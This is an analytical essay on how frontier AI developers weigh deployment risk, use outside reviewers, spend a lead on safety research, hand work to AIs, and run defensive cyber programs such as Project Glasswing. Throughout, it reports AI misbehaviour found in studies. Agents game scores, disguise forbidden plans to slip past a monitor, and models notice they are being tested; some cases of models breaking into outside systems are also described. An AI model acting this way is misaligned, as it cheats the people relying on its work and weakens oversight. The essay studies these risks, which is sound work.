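Rivals make the same calculation. Imagine two companies, each of which puts the risk from its own system at 6 per cent and the risk from the other's at 20. Each deploys to protect the world from the other. Even if both are right about their own systems, the two together carry a risk of 11.6 per cent, unless the systems also provide some protection. This risk was unnecessary, since each company deployed only because of the danger from the other. b is partly a forecast of what rivals will decide, although the formula treats it as fixed, and those rivals are also trying to forecast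 what the developer will decide. If a developer could convince its rivals that it would wait, b might fall.

### Pooled estimates, outside review and fixed thresholds

Developers can reduce the unilateralist's curse by deploying only when the estimated benefit reaches a set margin. In the five-developer example, a margin of about three percentage points would bring the group's chance of wrongly deploying back down to 37 per cent. If the five instead averaged their estimates and followed the result, the chance would fall to 23 per cent. But pooling estimates requires competitors to reveal what they know, and it cannot correct an error that they all share. Companies that use similar tests will tend to miss similar things.

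An outside reviewer avoids both the secrecy and some of the self-interest. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that it had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. A reviewer that examines several companies can also help with b. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the companies took part voluntarily, and much of b may come from developers that would refuse.

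Amodei has compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take back any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could stop a deployment. They matter less if its job is to correct a company's estimate of a, which requires access and expertise more than power.

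In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants reviewers to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. A catastrophe would harm those scientists as much as anyone, but they would gain much less than company staff from faster AI development. Publication also lets others judge the reviewers, which makes it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

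A developer can also decide which findings would make it stop, before it knows what it would lose by stopping. This guards against rationalisation, but only if people can tell when a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most to automated research are also becoming harder to measure.

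Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons before publishing its August risk report. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei defended the company's earlier rewrite of its scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a threshold written years before anyone has seen the system may be badly chosen. But the argument for flexibility will always be most tempting when a threshold is about to constrain the developer. Fixing thresholds in advance gives real protection only if someone outside the company must approve changes.

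### How well a developer can know its own risk

Anthropic has published more about its own value of *a* than most developers. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Karnofsky was one of the report's four authors. By August 2026 the company's overall judgement was that the risk was low. The break-even calculation needs a number, and "low" could describe either a 1 per cent or a 5 per cent risk, which fall on opposite sides of the 1.2 per cent threshold.

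Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the August argument in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

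The doubt about detection is the most damaging to any estimate of a. Suppose a developer initially gives a 10 per cent chance that its system would cause a catastrophe, and that every safe system would pass its assessment. If 80 per cent of dangerous systems would also pass, a favourable result reduces the chance only to about 8 per cent, still above the 7 per cent break-even value. If just 20 per cent of them would pass, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The developer cannot tell from the result which case it is in, and it has no collection of known dangerous systems of similar ability on which to measure how often its assessment would miss one.

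METR (2026) had raised a related concern in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's ability to notice tests might weaken the assessment of the model's alignment.

Limited capability is a firmer reason for confidence, since a model that is unable to take over won't do so, whatever its aims. But evaluators also struggle to establish what a model cannot do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but did not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on past trends and a small amount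 of information from Anthropic.

Companies do not always know what their models have already done, either. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which a model had broken into outside systems, and found three. It found a fourth only after assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, because its first search had missed a set of tests with internet access. METR's involvement therefore improved the company's knowledge before METR had reached any conclusions. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

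This evidence supports a low but imprecise value of a for the models of mid-2026. It is much less informative about the system in the deployment problem, because the developer of transformative AI could no longer point to limited capability. It would have to rely on safeguards and alignment training, where METR found the evidence weakest.

### Two forecasts for Magma

Lifland gave Magma a 25 per cent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe in Karnofsky's scenario, and the co-author gave it 56 per cent. Each also gave a range for where their estimate might end up after a few months of full-time thought, which was 10 to 50 per cent for Lifland and 42 to 78 per cent for the co-author. Lifland guessed that Karnofsky's own figure was about 50 per cent.

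Lifland and the co-author disagreed most about what counts as success. The co-author assumed that it is enough for AI systems to try to do what their users intend. Lifland was more than 95 per cent confident that Magma would eventually need an AI with values so good that humanity could safely give it full control of the future, which is much harder to build. Lifland thought the most promising ways to build one depended on a lot of help from other AIs, and probably on new theoretical insights. Lifland also expected attackers to have the advantage over defenders, and so thought Magma might extend the period of low risk by a few years at most.

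The co-author's simulation combined smaller estimates to reach 56 per cent. The co-author gave a 10 to 60 per cent chance that AI would follow its users' intentions without months of special work. If it did not, there was an even chance that Magma would have advanced AI assistants useful enough to help fix the problem. Magma's estimated chance of success was 50 to 90 per cent with their help and 10 per cent without it. Using the middle of each range gives about 61 per cent, close to the simulation's result.

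These forecasts are personal judgements from 2022, before researchers had today's evidence about misbehaving models. The two forecasters had worked through the same scenario together, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than two. But both forecasts imply a total risk far higher than the roughly 20 per cent in the middle column of the table, even with a careful company in the lead.

Both forecasters also thought that extra effort would change the outcome only slightly. If half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared, Lifland expected Magma's chance of success to fall by 3 per cent of its value, or less than one percentage point, and the co-author expected 0.4 per cent. Lifland's main reason was that success depends largely on how difficult alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. If so, careful and careless developers will tend to succeed or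 fail together. Deploying would then add less danger than the calculation that treats developers' outcomes as independent implies, but a developer would also have less reason to believe that its care had made its system safe.

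## Spending the lead on safety work

A developer that decides to wait has to use the time to improve safety. The most direct way is to burn the lead, which means slowing or stopping capability work and using the company's staff, computers and AI systems for safety research until a rival gets too close.

The time available for safety work depends on who is willing to provide it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described five plans, ordered from most to least political will.

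| Plan | Who provides the time | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading company | Its own lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

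Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. Extra time probably explains only part of the difference, since governments that would agree to ten years of delay would presumably be more careful in other ways too. After weighing how likely each situation was against how much risk it carried, Greenblatt still thought people should mainly work on Plans C and D. Under those two plans, the outcome depends heavily on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

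### A plan for a short lead

In 2026 Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote what they call a very rough draft of a roadmap for Plan C. It accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments follow the ten-year plan. The hypothetical company in the roadmap is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. Its leaders would slow down for several months to avoid a takeover, but they lean towards pressing on and would accept a large risk to stay in front. The top companies are at most a few months apart in late 2026, so a real leader would be near the bottom of the 1-to-12-month range.

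The first phase is preparation, which lasts until AI roughly triples the research labour the company can draw on. Until then, the company's models are too weak to be a major takeover threat or to transform safety research.

Once models pass that point, they can do a great deal of safety research, but they could also do serious harm if they are scheming, that is, covertly pursuing their own aims. The company therefore treats them as untrusted, and restricts and monitors what they do. It worries most that they will plant hidden aims in their successors or sabotage the safety research. Meanwhile, it has them run experiments, build tests and attack the company's safeguards.

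Much of the research consists of repeatedly testing how a model behaves, changing its training and testing it again. Researchers hold back some tests to see whether the improvement carries over to new situations. Because a scheming model could fake its results, they also study models that they have deliberately made deceptive, and hope that whatever works on those will work on a model that became deceptive on its own. Greenblatt and Larsen accept that these methods could fail without anyone noticing.

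The pause begins when models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research if the company can make them trustworthy. Nobody knows how capable they would need to be, and Larsen's 80 per cent range for how much such models would speed up AI research is 5 to 100 times. During the pause, the company stops making its models more capable and spends most of its remaining lead improving their alignment and judgement. It saves some time for after the handoff, when the models take over the work and decisions of developing and aligning their successors.

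After the handoff, the AIs still have to deal with other developers. They could share an alignment method cheap enough for rivals to adopt, stay ahead of every rival, win support for regulation, or sabotage rival projects.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that the most likely outcome of this plan is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, because a few months and one company's resources are too little to give much confidence that the plan is safe. It is therefore worth following only if the alternatives are worse. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect real companies to do something less sensible.

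### When to stop

A company can use each month of its lead only once. If AI doubles the speed of safety research today and will multiply it by six next year, a month's pause gives the company two months' worth of research now or six months' worth next year. A later pause also lets researchers study models more like the ones they are worried about. These are the main reasons Greenblatt and Larsen give for pausing late.

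The argument depends on the company getting that far without a catastrophe. If its safeguards stopped working on weaker models, it would have reason to pause sooner. A very long lead would also allow it to pause sooner. Poor security can favour slowing down early too. If rivals advance mainly by stealing the company's models and methods, they will slow down when it does, so it will lose little of its lead.

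Greenblatt and Larsen would continue past the threshold if stronger models would speed up safety research enough to justify their extra danger. They doubt this, because by then the research will probably be limited by how quickly people can understand and check the models' work.

Another weakness of a late pause is that the company must stop when its models are most valuable. It must also recognise when it has reached the threshold, and METR's researchers have found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. A company that plans to stop later may decide at each stage that it is still too early.

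Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, gave even bolder advice in a 2025 plan for Magma. Until AI triples the speed of AI software research, Magma should advance about as fast as it can and refuse safety measures that would slow it by more than about 5 per cent. Clymer thought that models below this level posed little danger, and that staying in front would give Magma influence when it mattered. Magma's safety work in this period would mostly be preparation: warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building security against the most capable thieves, which takes years.

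Beyond that point, Clymer left Magma a choice between automating its research, joining a long coordinated pause and dropping out of the race. Clymer preferred the pause if other developers would agree to it, and called the threefold figure fairly arbitrary.

Advancing quickly may not be justified for much longer. METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks has about doubled, which is less than the tripling Clymer uses as a threshold. But Greenblatt and Larsen set their threshold in terms of research labour, and tripling the labour speeds up progress by less than three times, because experiments also need computing power. By their measure, Anthropic's preparation phase could already be over. Clymer's advice also has a drawback that grows as more companies follow it. If every developer advances at full speed until the threshold, they all reach it sooner and less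 prepared.

### How much research a few months can buy

Clymer pointed out that eight months of research at ten times the normal speed would contain more than six years of progress. That assumes AI speeds up every part of the work. Some parts may stay slow, such as people reading results, long experiments and decisions that require a meeting. If a share s of the work stays at normal speed and AI does the rest k times as fast, then t months yield

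t / (s + (1 − s)/k)

months of ordinary research. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole computer.

Suppose the company with an eight-month lead spends 4.5 months on safety research and keeps 3.5 in reserve. If AI makes all of this research ten times faster, the company gets 45 months' worth done. If AI cannot speed up a fifth of the work, the company gets only about 16 months' worth done.

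| Share of work AI cannot speed up | AI does the rest 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 45 months | 225 months |
| 10% | 11 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| 20% | 10 months | 16 months | 21 months |
| 40% | 8 months | 10 months | 11 months |

Starting from the 16-month case, making the AI five times faster adds about five months of research, while halving the slow share adds about eight. This supports stopping at the threshold, because a company limited by human checking gains little from a faster model and takes on more danger by building one. It also suggests the company should use its preparation phase to make results easier to check.

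Greenblatt expects AI to speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety results are harder to verify. In one of his estimates, the safety speed-up is the capability speed-up raised to the power of 0.6. A tenfold capability speed-up gives about a fourfold safety speed-up, or 18 months of safety research in 4.5 months. If the company kept working on capability at full speed during that time, it would also do 45 months of capability research. Using AI for both kinds of research would therefore leave safety further behind, which is why the plan includes a pause.

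### What automated researchers did in 2026

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a test on a problem with a clear numerical score. In this problem, a weak model teaches a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The score is 0 if the stronger model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, costing about $18,000, and scored 0.97.

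The success was narrower than these scores suggest. On tasks the agents had not worked on, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but 0.47 in coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, although the company tested only one method and used a simple way of scoring it. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the stronger model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher.

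*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying hidden instructions. Each method they proposed could train a model for about half an hour on one chip. On all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents never saw.

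The experiment also included ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents were not much faster than the people. Their main advantage was price, at about $4 an hour in model fees compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company could run far more of them at once.

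The result most relevant to Plan C came from a smaller trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score in simulated misbehaviour tests to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model therefore did a useful part of the work of aligning a stronger one, a step that a series of handoffs would have to repeat. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the tests covered only the ten chosen failures.

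A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In some, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals".

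Both experiments used problems that a computer can score within hours. Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous failures to appear only when a model works independently for days, which would make each test of a solution take much longer. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability.

### Research that is hard to check

A company spending its lead on safety also has to decide which research is worth doing, and models are much weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and human researchers would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Almost all the models scored close to chance,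 and the margin of error for each is about ten points either way, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank them.

The human results are at least as worrying, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement reached 77 per cent after they discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements and pairs with a wide gap in scores. If experts seldom agree on which safety research is good, a company has no dependable standard for training its models to judge that research.

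Models also lag behind people at proposing research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that human researchers later published. Expert reviewers who did not know which were which found that the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and lagged furthest in expected success. A hurried reviewer could easily approve well-presented proposals that are unlikely to work.

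Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system even if none of its AI researchers is scheming. Training rewards the models for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people miss. The models may also make mistakes no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. Because copies of a model have the same training, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

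Shared mistakes matter most when a company combines many results into one judgement of safety. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is scheming, and the model then passes ten studies. A safe model would pass all of them, and a scheming model would pass each one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.01 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. The chance of scheming is then about 2 per cent, about 200 times higher, and a hundred more studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

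So the months of research in the earlier table are not all equally valuable. During a pause, AI could produce thousands more studies without the company learning much more about whether to trust its model. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most sciences later work exposes such errors, but here the company may discover its mistake only after deploying a misaligned system.

### Handing the work to AIs

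Even so, Plan C ends with the company relying on its models for this kind of judgement. Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that models as able as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. A company that checked everything would lose most of that speed, and a less careful rival could overtake it. But once people stop checking, they probably cannot recover if the models turn out to be misaligned.

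Greenblatt thinks the models need only be aligned and wise enough to make their successors more aligned and wiser, a condition he calls the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. He thinks that if the handoff starts well, the AIs have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the remaining risks with only a small or moderate further lead, such as one month.

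That estimate leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is reaching a good starting point. Greenblatt's essay mostly assumes that the company has already ruled out scheming, and suggests aiming for models that match top human experts in safety research, strategy and judgement. The *TASTE* results suggest that models in August 2026 were well short of that target, at least in judging research.

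Greenblatt would hand safety work over to models only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because weaker models are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. A stronger model might do the work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, but this would save little time if people had already spent months preparing the handoff.

He expects companies to do the opposite. Handing over decisions sounds more frightening than building a better model, so they will probably keep improving their models while people nominally remain in charge. Eventually staff will no longer be able to follow what the models are doing, and the handoff will have happened without anyone choosing when or testing whether the models were ready.

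*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes trusting AIs from letting them make decisions. It compares letting them decide to a child king relying on a grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will go to war. A company could believe that its models will never lie or disobey and still have good reason not to let them decide everything. A reply argues that giving up control may be right even when there is a serious chance that the models are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. A developer that accepts this argument should be very sure that the alternatives are worse, since a failed handoff also ends any chance that a rival would stumble or that governments would step in.

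Supporters of handoff also disagree about how much control to hand over. Greenblatt wants people to keep control of long-term questions, such as how to govern the world. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing decisions to philosophically reflective AIs because they are likely to be wiser and more virtuous than people. This justification for a handoff is much harder to establish than lack of time, and the 2026 experiments don't test it.

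A handoff might also lead to a slowdown. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that aligned AIs would be frightened by the pace of progress and might slow it within a couple of weeks, because they could negotiate better than people and rivals might trust them more. But rivals would have to believe that the AIs were aligned, which the company itself would have struggled to establish.

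### Leaving the race

A cautious company could also stop developing more capable models and let its rivals overtake it. Greenblatt has called this "self-immolation", after the form of protest. The company could then use all its staff and computers for safety research and give the results to whichever developer eventually carries out a handoff. Giving up first place would also give governments and competitors stronger evidence that the company believes its own warnings. The remaining leaders might feel less pressure to hurry.

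The main objection is that competitors may lack the time or interest to use the research, and a company that has left the race can't make them. Karnofsky similarly thinks many competitors would simply be delighted at their better odds. Greenblatt and Larsen find the objection plausible but warn that it is suspiciously convenient for a company that wants to continue. They also think chief executives would almost certainly refuse to withdraw, though they find it quite plausible that people will later look back on withdrawal as the obviously moral choice.

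Clymer thought that how much a company spends on safety should depend largely on its position. A company among the leaders has a lot of influence to lose, but one that is falling behind will soon lose its influence anyway, so it should spend heavily on safety while its models still matter.

Withdrawal could be worthwhile even if it reduced the danger from other developers only slightly. In the earlier example with an inaction risk of 20 per cent, the best choice left a total risk of 18.5 per cent. A company that withdraws adds no action risk of its own, so leaving would be better if its example and research brought the danger from others below 18.5 per cent. But that danger could rise if the company's departure meant that the least careful developer set the pace.

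When several companies are within a few months of one another, one company leaving the race would delay the most advanced AI only slightly. Most of the value of leaving would have to come from persuading others, and a company can leave only once. Leaving would probably be more persuasive if the company were the clear leader, because it would be giving up more than a company that was already losing.

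## Giving defenders the strongest system first

A developer that stays in the race can also use its lead for defensive deployment, protecting others before rivals have comparable systems. The most complete real-world trial is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software so that people can fix them before attackers have similar models.

The project began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find a flaw in a program and build an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw) without human help. As Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. The company thought no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing such a model. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software,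 and used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Large companies build such code into their products, but its maintainers are often volunteers.

Karnofsky reserved defensive deployment for trusted systems. But finding flaws requires less trust than most uses, because a person can reproduce a reported flaw to check whether it is real. A developer can therefore start this work before it knows whether its model is aligned. Trust matters more once the model also writes the repairs, because a misaligned model could hide a new flaw in them.

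### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

The model first lists suspected flaws and estimates how serious each one is. Anthropic or an outside security firm then reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. Anthropic sends a private report to the maintainers, who write a patch that users then have to install. By convention, the finder keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears if that happens sooner. This gives users time to update before attackers learn the details.

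The table follows flaws in open-source software through these stages. The May figures come mostly from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), with two totals from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The November figures are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Stage | High or critical, May | All severities, May | All severities, November |
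|---|---|---|---|
| Model suspects a flaw | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| People check it | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| They confirm it is real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers patch it | 75 | 97 | 217 |

In May, 90.6 per cent of the checked flaws in the first column were real, and 62.4 per cent were confirmed as high or critical severity. If the unchecked flaws were similar, the model had found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity, about fifty for every one that maintainers had patched.

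Finding flaws had become easy, but each later stage still took skilled people's time. Maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Many were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also pointed out that most of the 90-day periods had not yet ended, and that it had probably overlooked patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

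The backlog did not clear with time, and the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched fell from 6 per cent in May to 4 per cent by early November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later gave a higher count of 629 patches for the same 5,087 reports, and unannounced patches may explain some of the difference. Even on that count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no confirmed patch.

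Checking fell further behind as well. Between the late August and early November updates, the model added 11,813 suspected flaws while outside reviewers checked 1,368. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free, opt-in code-scanning service for maintainers. Maintainers who use it do the checking themselves, so the service shifts much of the work to people who were already short of time. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen did not describe security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

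Companies fixed their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a commercial tool that runs on a weaker public model, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Glasswing by then. A company has paid staff who know the code, and it doesn't have to persuade a stranger to act on a private report. Mozilla, a Glasswing partner, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. So organisations that already had security teams gained most quickly.

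A patch also protects only the users who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw is. Chmura expected more attacks on flaws that were publicly known but still unpatched in many places. Some software in power stations and other infrastructure is hard to update.

Human checking limits automated safety research in the same way. Anthropic's partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches too, which could ease the labour shortage. But if people stop checking those patches carefully, the software's safety will depend on whether the model is aligned.

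### How long the head start lasted

According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic estimated at launch that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many companies would have one within 6 to 12 months.

OpenAI seemed to catch up within weeks, but some of the early comparisons used an unfinished version of Anthropic's model. At the end of April the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview Anthropic gave its partners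 was seven months ahead of the existing trend, and GPT-5.5 about three. The four-month gap is very uncertain, since the plausible range for Mythos Preview alone was three to 13 months.

By late June, the gap had closed on at least some tests. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. That month, the US government also ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5.

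OpenAI's progress alone did not end the defenders' head start, because OpenAI also restricted its most permissive cyber models. The more important date came in late August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 and anyone could run a comparable model without restrictions. Z.ai had announced the model on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

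Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in a direct comparison the Chinese model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

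The defenders' head start was therefore just under five months, shorter than the low end of either of Anthropic's forecasts. This should not have been a complete surprise. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

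The roughly 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the expected release of GLM-5.3's weights were too few for the usual way of handling software flaws. If a maintainer took the full 90 days usually allowed to finish a patch, and users then had 45 days to install it, that would take 135 days. About a week would be left to find the flaw, check it and write the report.

In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company explained that other models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping one secret for three months no longer protects anyone. It also admitted that it had not yet published some serious flaws that were past its existing deadline. The shorter deadline gives maintainers a stronger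 reason to fix flaws quickly, but if they cannot do so in time, publication will give attackers the details of an unpatched flaw. Anthropic plans to make exceptions for software that cannot be fixed that quickly.

It is less clear whether attackers have made much use of the new models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that attackers are not using the model, because they can run it on their own computers, where nobody else sees their prompts.

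### What attacking models could do by December

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. A model starts with access to part of the network and has to take over the rest. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of a cyber range called The Last Ones. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range with stronger security controls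 and no deliberately planted way in.

| Reported | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
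| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result does not mean that a customer could break into a well-defended company with the public version. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took it seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

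The result also limits what one round of repairs can achieve. A network can be open to attack because of weak passwords or careless settings, which no software patch will fix, and a stronger model may find ways in that an earlier one missed. If so, defenders need early access to each new generation of models, and a cautious developer has to keep its lead to provide that access.

Anthropic hopes instead that defenders will gain a permanent advantage. Developers could have AI check their code before releasing it, leaving attackers fewer flaws to exploit. This could work if a program contains few enough serious flaws for defenders to find nearly all of them. Curl, one of the world's most heavily audited programs, offers some support, since Mythos Preview at first found just one low-severity flaw in it. Most software has been audited far less, so defenders may need years of repairs to gain this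 advantage.

### Other companies' access schemes

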